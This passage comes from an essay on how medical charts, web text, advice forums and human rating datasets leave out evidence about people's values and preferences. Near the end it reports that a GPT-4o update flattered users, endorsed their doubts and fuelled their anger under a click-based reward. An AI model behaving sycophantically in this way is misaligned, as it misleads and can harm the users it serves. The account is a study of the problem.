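The only quantity missing from the record is $P(Y{=}1\mid x,T{=}0)$, the risk among untested patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, doctors test 100 of them, and 20 of those have a blockage. If the doctors chose at random, the overall risk is 20 per cent. If they chose patients using something that isn't in the chart, such as a grey face, and only 1 per cent of the untested patients have a blockage, the overall risk is 2.9 per cent. The test results fit both possibilities equally well. Without an assumption about how doctors choose, the risk could be anywhere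 from 2 to 92 per cent.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied emergency patients who might have been having a heart attack. They trained a program on patients whom doctors had tested, to predict from each patient's earlier record whether testing would lead to treatment for a blocked artery. They then looked for patients whose doctors had made testing decisions that didn't match the program's predictions. A mismatch alone doesn't show that the doctor was wrong, because the doctor may have seen something the record omits, such as a grey face.

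Doctors tested some patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests seldom found anything to treat, so some of the testing was unnecessary. Doctors also left some patients with a high predicted risk untested. These patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them next. Many went on to have serious heart problems or die, which suggests that their doctors did not have reassuring information that the prediction lacked.

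One alternative remained. The doctors might have left these patients alone because treatment would not have helped them. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some emergency shifts test more patients than others, for reasons that have little to do with who happens to arrive. High-risk patients who came in during a shift that tested more were less likely to die afterwards. For low-risk patients, extra testing made no such difference. (Lakkaraju and colleagues also rely on differences between decision-makers, by using the cases that lenient judges released to estimate how a program would do if it were stricter.)

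Doctors were therefore testing some people unnecessarily and failing to test others who needed it. The evidence pointed to errors of judgement. Doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If they had simply cared too much about cost or lawsuits, they should have made mostly one kind of mistake, either too few tests or too many.

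A system that infers values from choices usually has to assume that people's choices serve their goals reasonably well. If it also assumes that doctors estimate risk accurately, it can explain why they leave some high-risk patients untested only by concluding that they care less about a heart attack when the patient has no chest pain. No doctor believes that. The doctors probably have the same goal as the system's designers but choose wrongly because they misjudge the risk. A system that copied their choices would repeat this error, and one that inferred values from the choices would treat the error as something the doctors value.

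### What patients would have wanted

Learning *patients'* values from charts is even harder. Agniel and colleagues note that a patient's preferences can influence whether a doctor orders an optional screening test. If the patient says no and the doctor writes nothing, the chart looks the same as if the doctor had decided against offering the test or forgotten about it.

Doctors do record some refusals. They have a reason to note when a patient rejects important advice, since the patient or family may later sue, but no such reason when a patient quietly accepts a treatment they would rather not have had. The record may therefore make patients seem either to agree with their doctors or to openly defy them, and hide the many who go along with reservations. I infer this from how clinics use their files, and I know of no study that has measured it directly.

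The issue matters in practice because researchers have proposed using such records to represent the wishes of patients who can no longer express them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training a language model on material about one person, including their earlier treatment decisions, to predict what they would choose. They argue that relatives often struggle to guess what the patient would want and find the responsibility distressing. An earlier proposal would have predicted a patient's wishes from the preferences of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons, an objection that using personal material partly answers.

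A model can learn less about a patient's values if its material is mostly a hospital chart. The chart might show that a woman accepted chemotherapy twice, but omit that the second time was for her daughter's sake, because she brought this up herself while the doctor was writing about the dose. A model could predict a third acceptance from the chart and be wrong about the reason, and the error would matter once the daughter's situation changed. Letters, messages and recorded conversations would be better evidence, for patients who had left any.

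Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check doctors' decisions against later heart attacks and deaths. Where a result is missing but doctors nearly always agree, some researchers use the agreement as a substitute. Neither method works well for learning a patient's wishes, because no later event reveals what an unconscious person would have chosen, and doctors can agree on a treatment that the patient would have refused. The most direct check is to ask people while they can still answer, and to include questions their doctors never asked.

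## Internet text and online moral advice

Most text on the internet exists because somebody chose to write it. Nobody has to post about an uneventful dinner the way a doctor has to write a note about an uneventful check-up. Language models start by learning from enormous amounts of this text, so what people don't bother to write could affect everything a model learns later.

### What people bother to write

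The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe, so speakers seldom mention it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for the effects of this habit in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They used the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them, and attributed it to Grice's maxim and a preference for interesting topics.

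The size of the gap is usually unknown because nobody records how often everyday events such as hugs happen. Crashes, however, are counted. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text contained 269,000 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes. There were about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one. This estimate is crude because people also write about crashes in other years and countries, but it is far above the thirtyfold difference in the invented town.

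Facts entered by hand can have the same problem. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story about Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense. The program once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database contained only famous people from that period.

### The colour of a banana

Colours are convenient for studying reporting bias because researchers can easily find out what colour things are. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared their ratings with the books. On average, colour words preceded 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3 per cent of mentions of objects that come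 in any colour, such as shirts and cars.

Paik and colleagues then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". On the objects with one typical colour, the best text-only model gave the right answer 42.9 per cent of the time. Simply choosing the colour that appeared most often before the object's name in the books would have scored 43.9 per cent. Models trained on pictures as well as text did better, but they still showed some of the bias. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, found a similar pattern when they added shapes, materials and sizes, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. (In their Wikipedia data, the most common colour for a penguin was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin.)

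All of these models were small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with much larger ones. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got 82.3 per cent of the single-colour objects right, and Google's largest PaLM model got 80.8 per cent. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 20, 32 and 54 per cent. Removing the examples lowered the two largest models' scores to 71.2 and 53.0 per cent. The largest models' answers also agreed more closely with people's ratings than with the counts from books, while small models' answers agreed more closely with the book counts.

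A model can learn that bananas are yellow even from text that more often calls them green. One explanation is that writers reveal what they take for granted while saying something else. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that a person normally has two legs. Similarly, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks. A model trained to predict the next word can use such sentences because what comes after "but" depends on what the writer expected.

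Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations, neither of which they tested. Large models may learn how people use words like "most", since someone who writes "green banana" is not claiming that most bananas are green. Or they may remember longer passages in which the colour and the object are several words apart, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Under either explanation, the models make better use of what people wrote without working out anything unstated.

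These results are four years old, and today's leading models are far more capable and often learn from images too, so they probably make few mistakes about bananas. Facts with more exceptions may be harder. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models, the oldest being BERT from 2018. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible. They were less consistent in preferring "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but possible. Courtesies are closer to the second case, because people can break them and sometimes have good reason to.

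### Datasets built from moral advice

Researchers who wanted to teach models about norms more directly needed descriptions of everyday behaviour with people's judgements attached. They found many on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with standard abbreviations for verdicts such as "you're the asshole", "not the asshole" and "everyone sucks here".

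Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built the dataset *Scruples* from 32,766 of these anecdotes, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 verdicts extracted from the replies. Half the anecdotes had eight verdicts or fewer. In one, the writer opened the door to an insurance salesman, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven people who voted blamed the salesman.

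Lourie and colleagues chose the forum partly to avoid reporting bias, arguing that fiction and non-fiction misrepresent the situations people actually encounter. This is a good reason, since few novelists or reporters would write about someone turning away a salesman. But the person who posted about this did so only after a friend had objected. Many other people have turned away a salesman without anyone minding, so they had nothing to ask. The forum covers much smaller matters than a court does, but most of them are still contested.

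*Social Chemistry 101* draws on a wider range of sources. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations for it:

| Source | Situations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit forum for confessions | 32,000 | 31% |
| "Am I the Asshole?" | 30,000 | 29% |
| Short stories about everyday events | 30,000 | 29% |
| "Dear Abby" newspaper advice column | 12,000 | 12% |

About 71 per cent of the situations therefore came from places where people confess or ask for advice. Forbes and colleagues partly offset this when they paid workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, explaining the basics as they would to a five-year-old. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the paper lists four rules, including that people should not steal and that it is OK to want revenge. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, many of which adults hardly ever say to each other.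 As with the judge's remark about visitors to McKennitt's cottage, an unusual case can lead someone to write down a rule that nobody disputes.

*Social Chemistry 101* then became a main source for the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used the bank to train Delphi, a model that replies to a short description of an act with a verdict such as "It's rude". Delphi learned a good deal about ordinary manners. It rated ignoring a friend's phone call as rude outside working hours but okay during them, and gave the opposite verdicts for a call from the boss. Delphi was correct on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3.

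Those test examples also came from the Norm Bank, so the score shows that Delphi had learned the collection well. Any kind of everyday conduct missing from the collection is also missing from the test. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, questioned whether the Norm Bank is a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and whether anyone could say what such a sample would look like. Nobody has a complete list of moral situations, but researchers can at least compare what people post with what happens to them during the day.

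### What people ask the forum

The largest study of the forum, *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025), covers 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with 11 million comments. The researchers read several hundred posts and listed 29 kinds of dilemma. More than 1,200 participants used the list to label 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest. A post could contain several kinds of dilemma.

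Relationships are the most common subject of the posts. In 44.2 per cent of posts, someone may have done something the other person in a relationship disapproved of, and in 24.0 per cent someone may have failed to do what the other person wanted or expected. Possible overreactions appeared in 35.7 per cent, unintended harm in 22.9 per cent and rudeness in 21.2 per cent.

The things people ask about most often aren't necessarily the ones others most condemn. On average, 31 per cent of the verdicts on a post went against the writer, weighting comments by user endorsements. When writers had failed to do what someone expected of them, the figure was only 23.6 per cent, the lowest of the 29 kinds of post. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people worry more than they need to about saying no. A model trained only on the questions might learn that refusing a relative's request is a serious matter,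 while one also trained on the replies would learn that it usually isn't.

Giving away a secret was the rarest kind of dilemma in a pilot study of 300 posts, at 3.3 per cent, but in the full dataset it was among the most harshly judged. The forum also has a category for concealing information, which would cover someone who knew about a friend's affair and said nothing. So the forum contains broken confidences and silences that somebody questioned, but the woman who heard about her friend's marriage over dinner and never repeated what she heard would have no reason to post.

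Yudkin and colleagues note that the worst cases of harm are also unlikely to appear, because a writer has to be in some doubt to post. The forum thus resembles the courts in Priest and Klein's model, where clear cases tend to settle before trial. Unlike a court, however, forum voters hear only the writer's side, which may be why most verdicts favour the writer.

Reddit's users are also unusually young, so Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a dilemma of their own. The kinds of dilemma common on the forum were mostly common in the survey too, with a correlation of 0.73. Unintended harm was the most common kind in the survey, ahead of relationship problems, which were the most common on the forum.

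This is good evidence that Reddit users worry about much the same things as other Americans. But the survey asked for an experience that "caused you to worry about whether you were in the wrong", so both samples left out everything people did without a second thought. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the forum represents moral life in general.

### Moral acts in an ordinary day

An earlier study, *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014), asked people about specific acts rather than their doubts. The researchers recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signaled their phones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 am and 9 pm. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it in their own words.

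The participants sent in 13,240 reports, and 28.9 per cent of these contained a moral or immoral act. Good acts were slightly more common than bad ones. The two studies sorted events into different categories, so only a loose comparison is possible:

| | Forum (Yudkin and colleagues) | Phone signals (Hofmann and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people report | Something they may have done wrong | Any moral or immoral act in the past hour |
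| Good acts | No category for them | 53% of the acts reported |
| Leading subjects | Obligations in relationships, overreactions | Care or harm (51%), fairness (14%), honesty (13%) |
| Leading settings | Family (21%), the office (8%), weddings (4%) | Public settings (64%), own home (23%) |

(The phone figures for settings leave out acts that people only heard about.) Weddings stand out, since few people spend close to 4 per cent of their lives at them. More importantly, all 29 of the forum study's categories describe something a person may have got wrong. Someone who gave a stranger directions could report it in the phone study, but would be unlikely to ask Reddit about it.

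Hofmann and colleagues also measured something close to a reporting bias for moral acts. Participants reported doing or receiving good acts more often than bad ones, but the acts they heard about from other people or through other channels were more than twice as likely to be bad as good. A model that learns about human conduct from the internet gets nearly all of its information second-hand, so it may underestimate how well people usually behave.

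The phone study probably misses routine moral acts too. In 71 per cent of reports, participants said that nothing moral or immoral had happened in the past hour. Many of them had presumably waited their turn, thanked someone or kept quiet about something private in that time without thinking of it as a moral act. They may also have been readier to report their good deeds than their bad ones. The study shows that good acts are common and that the forum largely omits them, but it can't show how often people perform courtesies automatically.

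### From colours to courtesies

A model can often recover an unspoken courtesy in the same way as the colour of a banana. "She didn't even say thank you" makes sense only if the writer expected thanks. In Gordon and Van Durme's web text, "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Some of those mentions must come from phrases like "it was late", but a program that extracted claims about people also found far more examples of lateness (31,168) than of punctuality (14). A model that relied on these counts would badly underestimate how punctual people are. It could still learn that they *ought* to be punctual, because people who write about lateness are often apologising or complaining.

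This works only if people sometimes break the rule and somebody minds enough to write about it. Permissions are therefore probably harder to learn than prohibitions. Suppose the woman who heard about her friend's marriage tells her own husband that evening. Many couples probably assume that this is allowed, and the friend may half expect it. If the husband keeps it to himself, nobody finds out or complains. Most of the written cases will be ones where the husband repeated it, and a model trained on them might advise people never to share a confidence with a spouse.

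People rarely mention it when they decide not to make a fuss. The ranchers of Shasta County, for example, had nothing to write down when they put up with a neighbour's stray cattle. The forum still contains evidence about norms of tolerance. More than a third of its posts raise the question of whether someone overreacted, and the replies contain a great deal about what people should let pass.

Courtesies also depend much more on circumstances than colours do. Bananas are nearly always yellow, but whether to answer the phone depends on who is calling and when, as Delphi's verdicts illustrate. A model needs evidence about each combination of circumstances, or a good way of generalising from those in its training data. Researchers can settle what colour a banana is by asking a few people, but people often disagree about manners, as do the paid raters who judge chatbots' answers.

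Current models can explain common courtesies when asked. How well they know the norms that people seldom mention is harder to measure, because the tests can have the same gaps as the training data. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses norms from *Social Chemistry 101*, so it depends largely on the same forums and advice column. Its examples from the confessions forum include rules against sleeping around and against misleading people about one's health. The arbitrary norms in *Reading the Room* avoid this problem, but they test whether a model can pick up a new rule rather than whether it already knows existing ones.

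The colour experiments are a good reason not to assume that a model will lack whatever is rare in text. They are weaker evidence about norms, because much more of other writing depends on the colour of a banana than on what a wife may tell her husband. A model might also know a courtesy and still misjudge how often it needs mentioning. Someone who mentions that a friend hasn't replied to a message for two days may just want help planning the weekend, but in the advice forums a detail like that usually introduces a dispute.

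## Human ratings used to train language models

Developers can pay people to rate ordinary answers. Nobody has to sue, complain or doubt their own conduct first, so paid ratings could cover many of the routine decisions that court files and advice forums miss. Whether they do depends on the people who build the dataset. They decide who asks the questions, which answers the raters see, what to tell the raters, which votes to keep and whether to ask for reasons, and each choice can leave information out of the dataset.

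Developers now train language models on much more than ratings, including text that models generate from written principles, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) still describes human feedback as central. Three public datasets show how people collect it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one from the AI company Anthropic. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether such data can reveal what people disagree about, then built a dataset called Community Alignment.

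| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Who asks the questions | Raters | Raters, steered towards values and controversy | Researchers and raters |
| Answers shown at first | 2 | Up to 4, from different models | 4, most of them written to differ |
| What the data keep | The choice | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The choice |
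| Reasons | None | Comments on each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

### Who asks the questions

Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages and could ask for help with anything that involved text. The researchers picked workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, because they expected people who had more interesting discussions to judge answers better too. They also discouraged repetition, so an ordinary user who asks every week how long to boil an egg would have been a poor fit. About 20 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the data, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced workers drifted towards esoteric topics.

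In a second set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues thought this was a good way to explore harmful behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching a model to behave well, since the conversations kept getting worse. People trying to cause trouble presumably send few of the mildly delicate requests that users make every day, such as asking how to get out of a friend's wedding.

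The PRISM researchers deliberately favoured contested subjects. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict were common subjects in the controversial conversations, and recipes and travel in the unguided ones. The mix affected which models did well. The model zephyr-7b ranked highly on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while claude-2 did the reverse. PRISM labels each conversation by type, so an analyst can separate the types or change their weights, which is seldom as easy with court files.

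*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examines which values datasets of human ratings contain. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data, giving each example one of seven values. Information seeking was the most common at 37 per cent, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31 per cent. Justice and rights was the least common at 3 per cent. The team then trained a program to apply these labels to three whole datasets, and the same broad pattern appeared in all of them.

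However, these shares mostly reflect what people asked about and are weak evidence of what they preferred. If raters had favoured knowledge over justice, the answers they chose should have contained more knowledge and less justice than the ones they rejected. The program labelled 33.8 per cent of the chosen examples and 33.7 per cent of the rejected ones as wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76 per cent of each as justice and rights. Even this comparison is weak, because the program read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each example. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the last answer, so the program may often have labelled the same text twice.

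The audit is still useful for showing how often each subject comes up. Most requests to an assistant don't raise a question of justice, so a small share of examples about justice doesn't show that people care little about it. But as Obi and colleagues point out, a small number of examples cannot cover the many ways such questions come up. In one of their 203 examples of justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the model replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" A learner would need different examples to find out how people think a shared inheritance should be divided.

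### Which answers they can choose between

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a religious rater will pick the best of them and be recorded as preferring a certain kind of secular answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use this example to explain why the range of answers matters, then test whether current models offer enough variety.

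The researchers built the test on two dimensions that account for much of the variation in surveys of people's values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and prepared three answers to each. For the prompts that concerned these dimensions, two answers represented opposite ends of one dimension and the third was balanced. A representative sample of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India saw 20 prompts each and chose between these answers and a standard one from the language model Llama.

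People in every country varied widely, and the average was close to balanced. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models without offering prepared answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, compared with only 41 per cent of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because each person's score rested on about 14 prompts at most across the two dimensions, while each model answered every prompt. But the models' tilt is clear even without comparing them to people. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 per cent of the time.

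Giving religious raters more weight would not fix this failure of coverage, because they never had the chance to choose the answer they wanted. Collecting answers from more models did not help much either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had a program choose whichever answer was closer to a given value, so they knew in advance what a model trained on those choices should learn. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models hardly changed. They beat their untrained versions on that value only about half the time.

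Changing the instructions worked much better. The researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. At least one traditional answer then appeared 60 per cent of the time, and at least one survival-oriented answer 53 per cent of the time. Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat the same models without that fine-tuning about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The models could evidently write traditional answers but didn't do so by default. Community Alignment uses this way of prompting. The test covered two dimensions that researchers already knew about, so it is harder to say whether the answers also vary in ways that no survey has measured.

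Developers sometimes narrow the choice further. For 52,000 of Anthropic's roughly 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness, the system typically wrote 16 candidate answers, and an earlier preference model chose which to show. Answers that the first raters undervalued were therefore less likely to reach later raters. Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to keep their answers to 50 words because people often favour long answers, which would have skewed the comparison. This control was sensible, but it left PRISM with little evidence about when people want a long answer.

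### Instructions and reasons

Anthropic's researchers gave their workers few instructions, asking them to choose the more helpful and honest answer and largely letting them decide what that meant. Bai and colleagues, like Lambert, value human feedback because it draws out intuitions that are hard to write down, such as a rater's sense that an answer is condescending.

But raters who rely on intuition can judge only what they notice. The researchers did not expect workers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The preference model trained on their choices made similar mistakes. In one test, it strongly favoured a confident but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections over an answer that admitted not knowing. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give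 50 per cent.

Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, but asked them what mattered to them. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had affected their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. People asked in general terms may not know what they will care about in a particular case, though Kirk and colleagues warn that the task's design could also explain the difference.

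Written reasons can help show what a choice was about. One Community Alignment rater preferred an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", a reason that a learner could apply to other questions from worried parents. The learner might have learned from the choice alone only that people like that answer's length or friendly tone. PRISM's comments, about 29 words on average, cover a whole conversation, so it can be unclear which answer they refer to. Anthropic's data have no comments. Asking for reasons may also change the choice, since a rater who has to justify it may prefer the answer that is easier to defend.

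### Votes that developers throw away

Most developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the common approach. It is the preference formula given at the start. Rearranged for two answers with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it becomes

$$ \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B.$$

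The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap should be 0.85.

Now suppose that a developer shows each pair to three randomly chosen raters and, to get clean data, keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three choose A with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, and all three choose B with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The developer keeps 37 per cent of such pairs, and A wins in 34.3 out of every 37, or 93 per cent. For any share *p* of people who prefer A, the log-odds in the record are

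$$\ln\frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = 3\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

exactly three times the true figure.

| People who prefer A | Pairs kept | A preferred, in the record | True score gap | Recorded score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 70% | 37% | 93% | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

Unlike litigation, which overrepresents disputes, a rule of unanimity removes three-quarters of the questions on which people split evenly and keeps nearly all of those on which almost everyone agrees. A learner would get plenty of routine decisions but would greatly underestimate how much people disagree about the rest.

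The record still ranks the answers correctly, and a developer who knew about the rule could divide the scores by three. Without that correction, the model could learn to favour the preferred answer too strongly. RLHF typically penalises a language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty is set so that the true scores would lead it to give A 70 per cent of the time, the tripled scores would lead it to give A 93 per cent of the time. Mixing datasets could be worse, because if a developer required three unanimous raters for questions about safety and only one for questions about style, the scores would give safety three times as much weight relative to style as the raters intended.

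The effect is smaller if the developer takes the majority vote of three raters and keeps every pair, in which case A wins 78 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference and counted the rest equally. A rule like this can reverse the result. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer A, 50 of them only slightly, and the other 30 strongly prefer B. Without the slight preferences, B wins by 30 to 20. Some people would defend that outcome because strong preferences arguably deserve more weight, but the data no longer show that most people preferred A.

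Choosing which pairs to *show* does not bias the estimates, as long as the choice depends only on the question and the answers, not on how people vote. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the longer answer to a homework question, but only 30 per cent prefer the longer answer to a message about grief. A dataset with nine homework questions for every message about grief still shows 70 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second. Having fewer votes on grief only makes that estimate noisier. In the terms used earlier, votes on pairs that were not shown are missing at random, while the unanimity rule makes votes missing not at random.

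This assumes that the preference model is correctly specified, meaning it can represent everything that affects people's choices. A model that could represent only the length of answers would learn that 66 per cent of people prefer long ones, and would recommend long answers to the bereaved. What it learned would also depend heavily on the mix of questions. If the developer never showed anyone a message about grief, the model's predictions about replies to such messages would be guesses.

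### What raters disagree about

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the usual assumption that disagreement is random noise around one fixed preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this with two datasets whose creators shared the individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Leaving aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 excludes examples with high disagreement, so filtering out disagreement has shaped real training data, although the filter did not require unanimity.

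The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten kinds. The table lists the more common ones. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
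| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about style and personal taste and another wrote 53. Raters can disagree about these answers without making a mistake, and a majority vote would hide the fact that some people want a short answer. The percentages are rough because they come from small samples and the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements. But errors clearly explain only a minority of the disagreements.

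Preference models trained in the usual way barely distinguish pairs of answers that divide raters from pairs on which raters agree. One that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained predicted scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The second gap should have been closer to the average for ties, which was 0.86. Training on every vote instead of the combined result did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

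PRISM gives an idea of how poorly a single set of scores can reflect individual preferences. In its American sample, even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's first choice when shown with three others. The result also depends on who does the rating. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of raters, let each group choose a model for everyone, and measured how much other people liked it. Models chosen by men tended to suit other people less well. Models chosen by white raters seemed to suit the population well on average, but they suited people who were not white less well than models chosen by a representative group.

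### Feedback that users volunteer

Companies can also learn from the people who use their products. Users have real questions and know what they want, which paid raters have to imagine. But rating is optional, and users rarely do it.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a programming assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6 per cent. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese assistant:

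| What the user did | Times |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated the question | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the question | 4,773 |
| Moved on too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complained | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
| Clicked "dislike" | 65 |

Users repeated or rephrased questions more than 230 times as often as they clicked "dislike". Not all of these users were unhappy, since someone may repeat a request to get a second poem. The users also volunteered to share their conversations, so they may not be typical. Still, both studies suggest that a developer who relies on clicks will hear from a very small part of the public.

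Users express satisfaction in conversation even less often than annoyance. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages, and explains that people often end the conversation once they have what they need. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns developers not to read silence as disapproval, and adds that some answers are more likely than others to provoke a reaction. For example, a funny poem may get a heart while a correct train time gets nothing, and a model trained on those reactions could easily learn that people value jokes more than correct train times.

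Paid raters would not reliably guess what the silent users thought. Hong and colleagues had three experienced call-centre workers read 50 conversations each and judge whether the user had been satisfied. They were right 66 to 74 per cent of the time.

Developers who use clicks have to decide which ones to trust. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models on heart reactions because they are plentiful enough, easy to interpret and associated with users coming back. But people come back to things that flatter them as well as things that serve them well.

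### Approval and regret

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its replies were too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the replies endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it could favour agreeable answers.

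Along with the clicks, the update included more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a test of the update without them.

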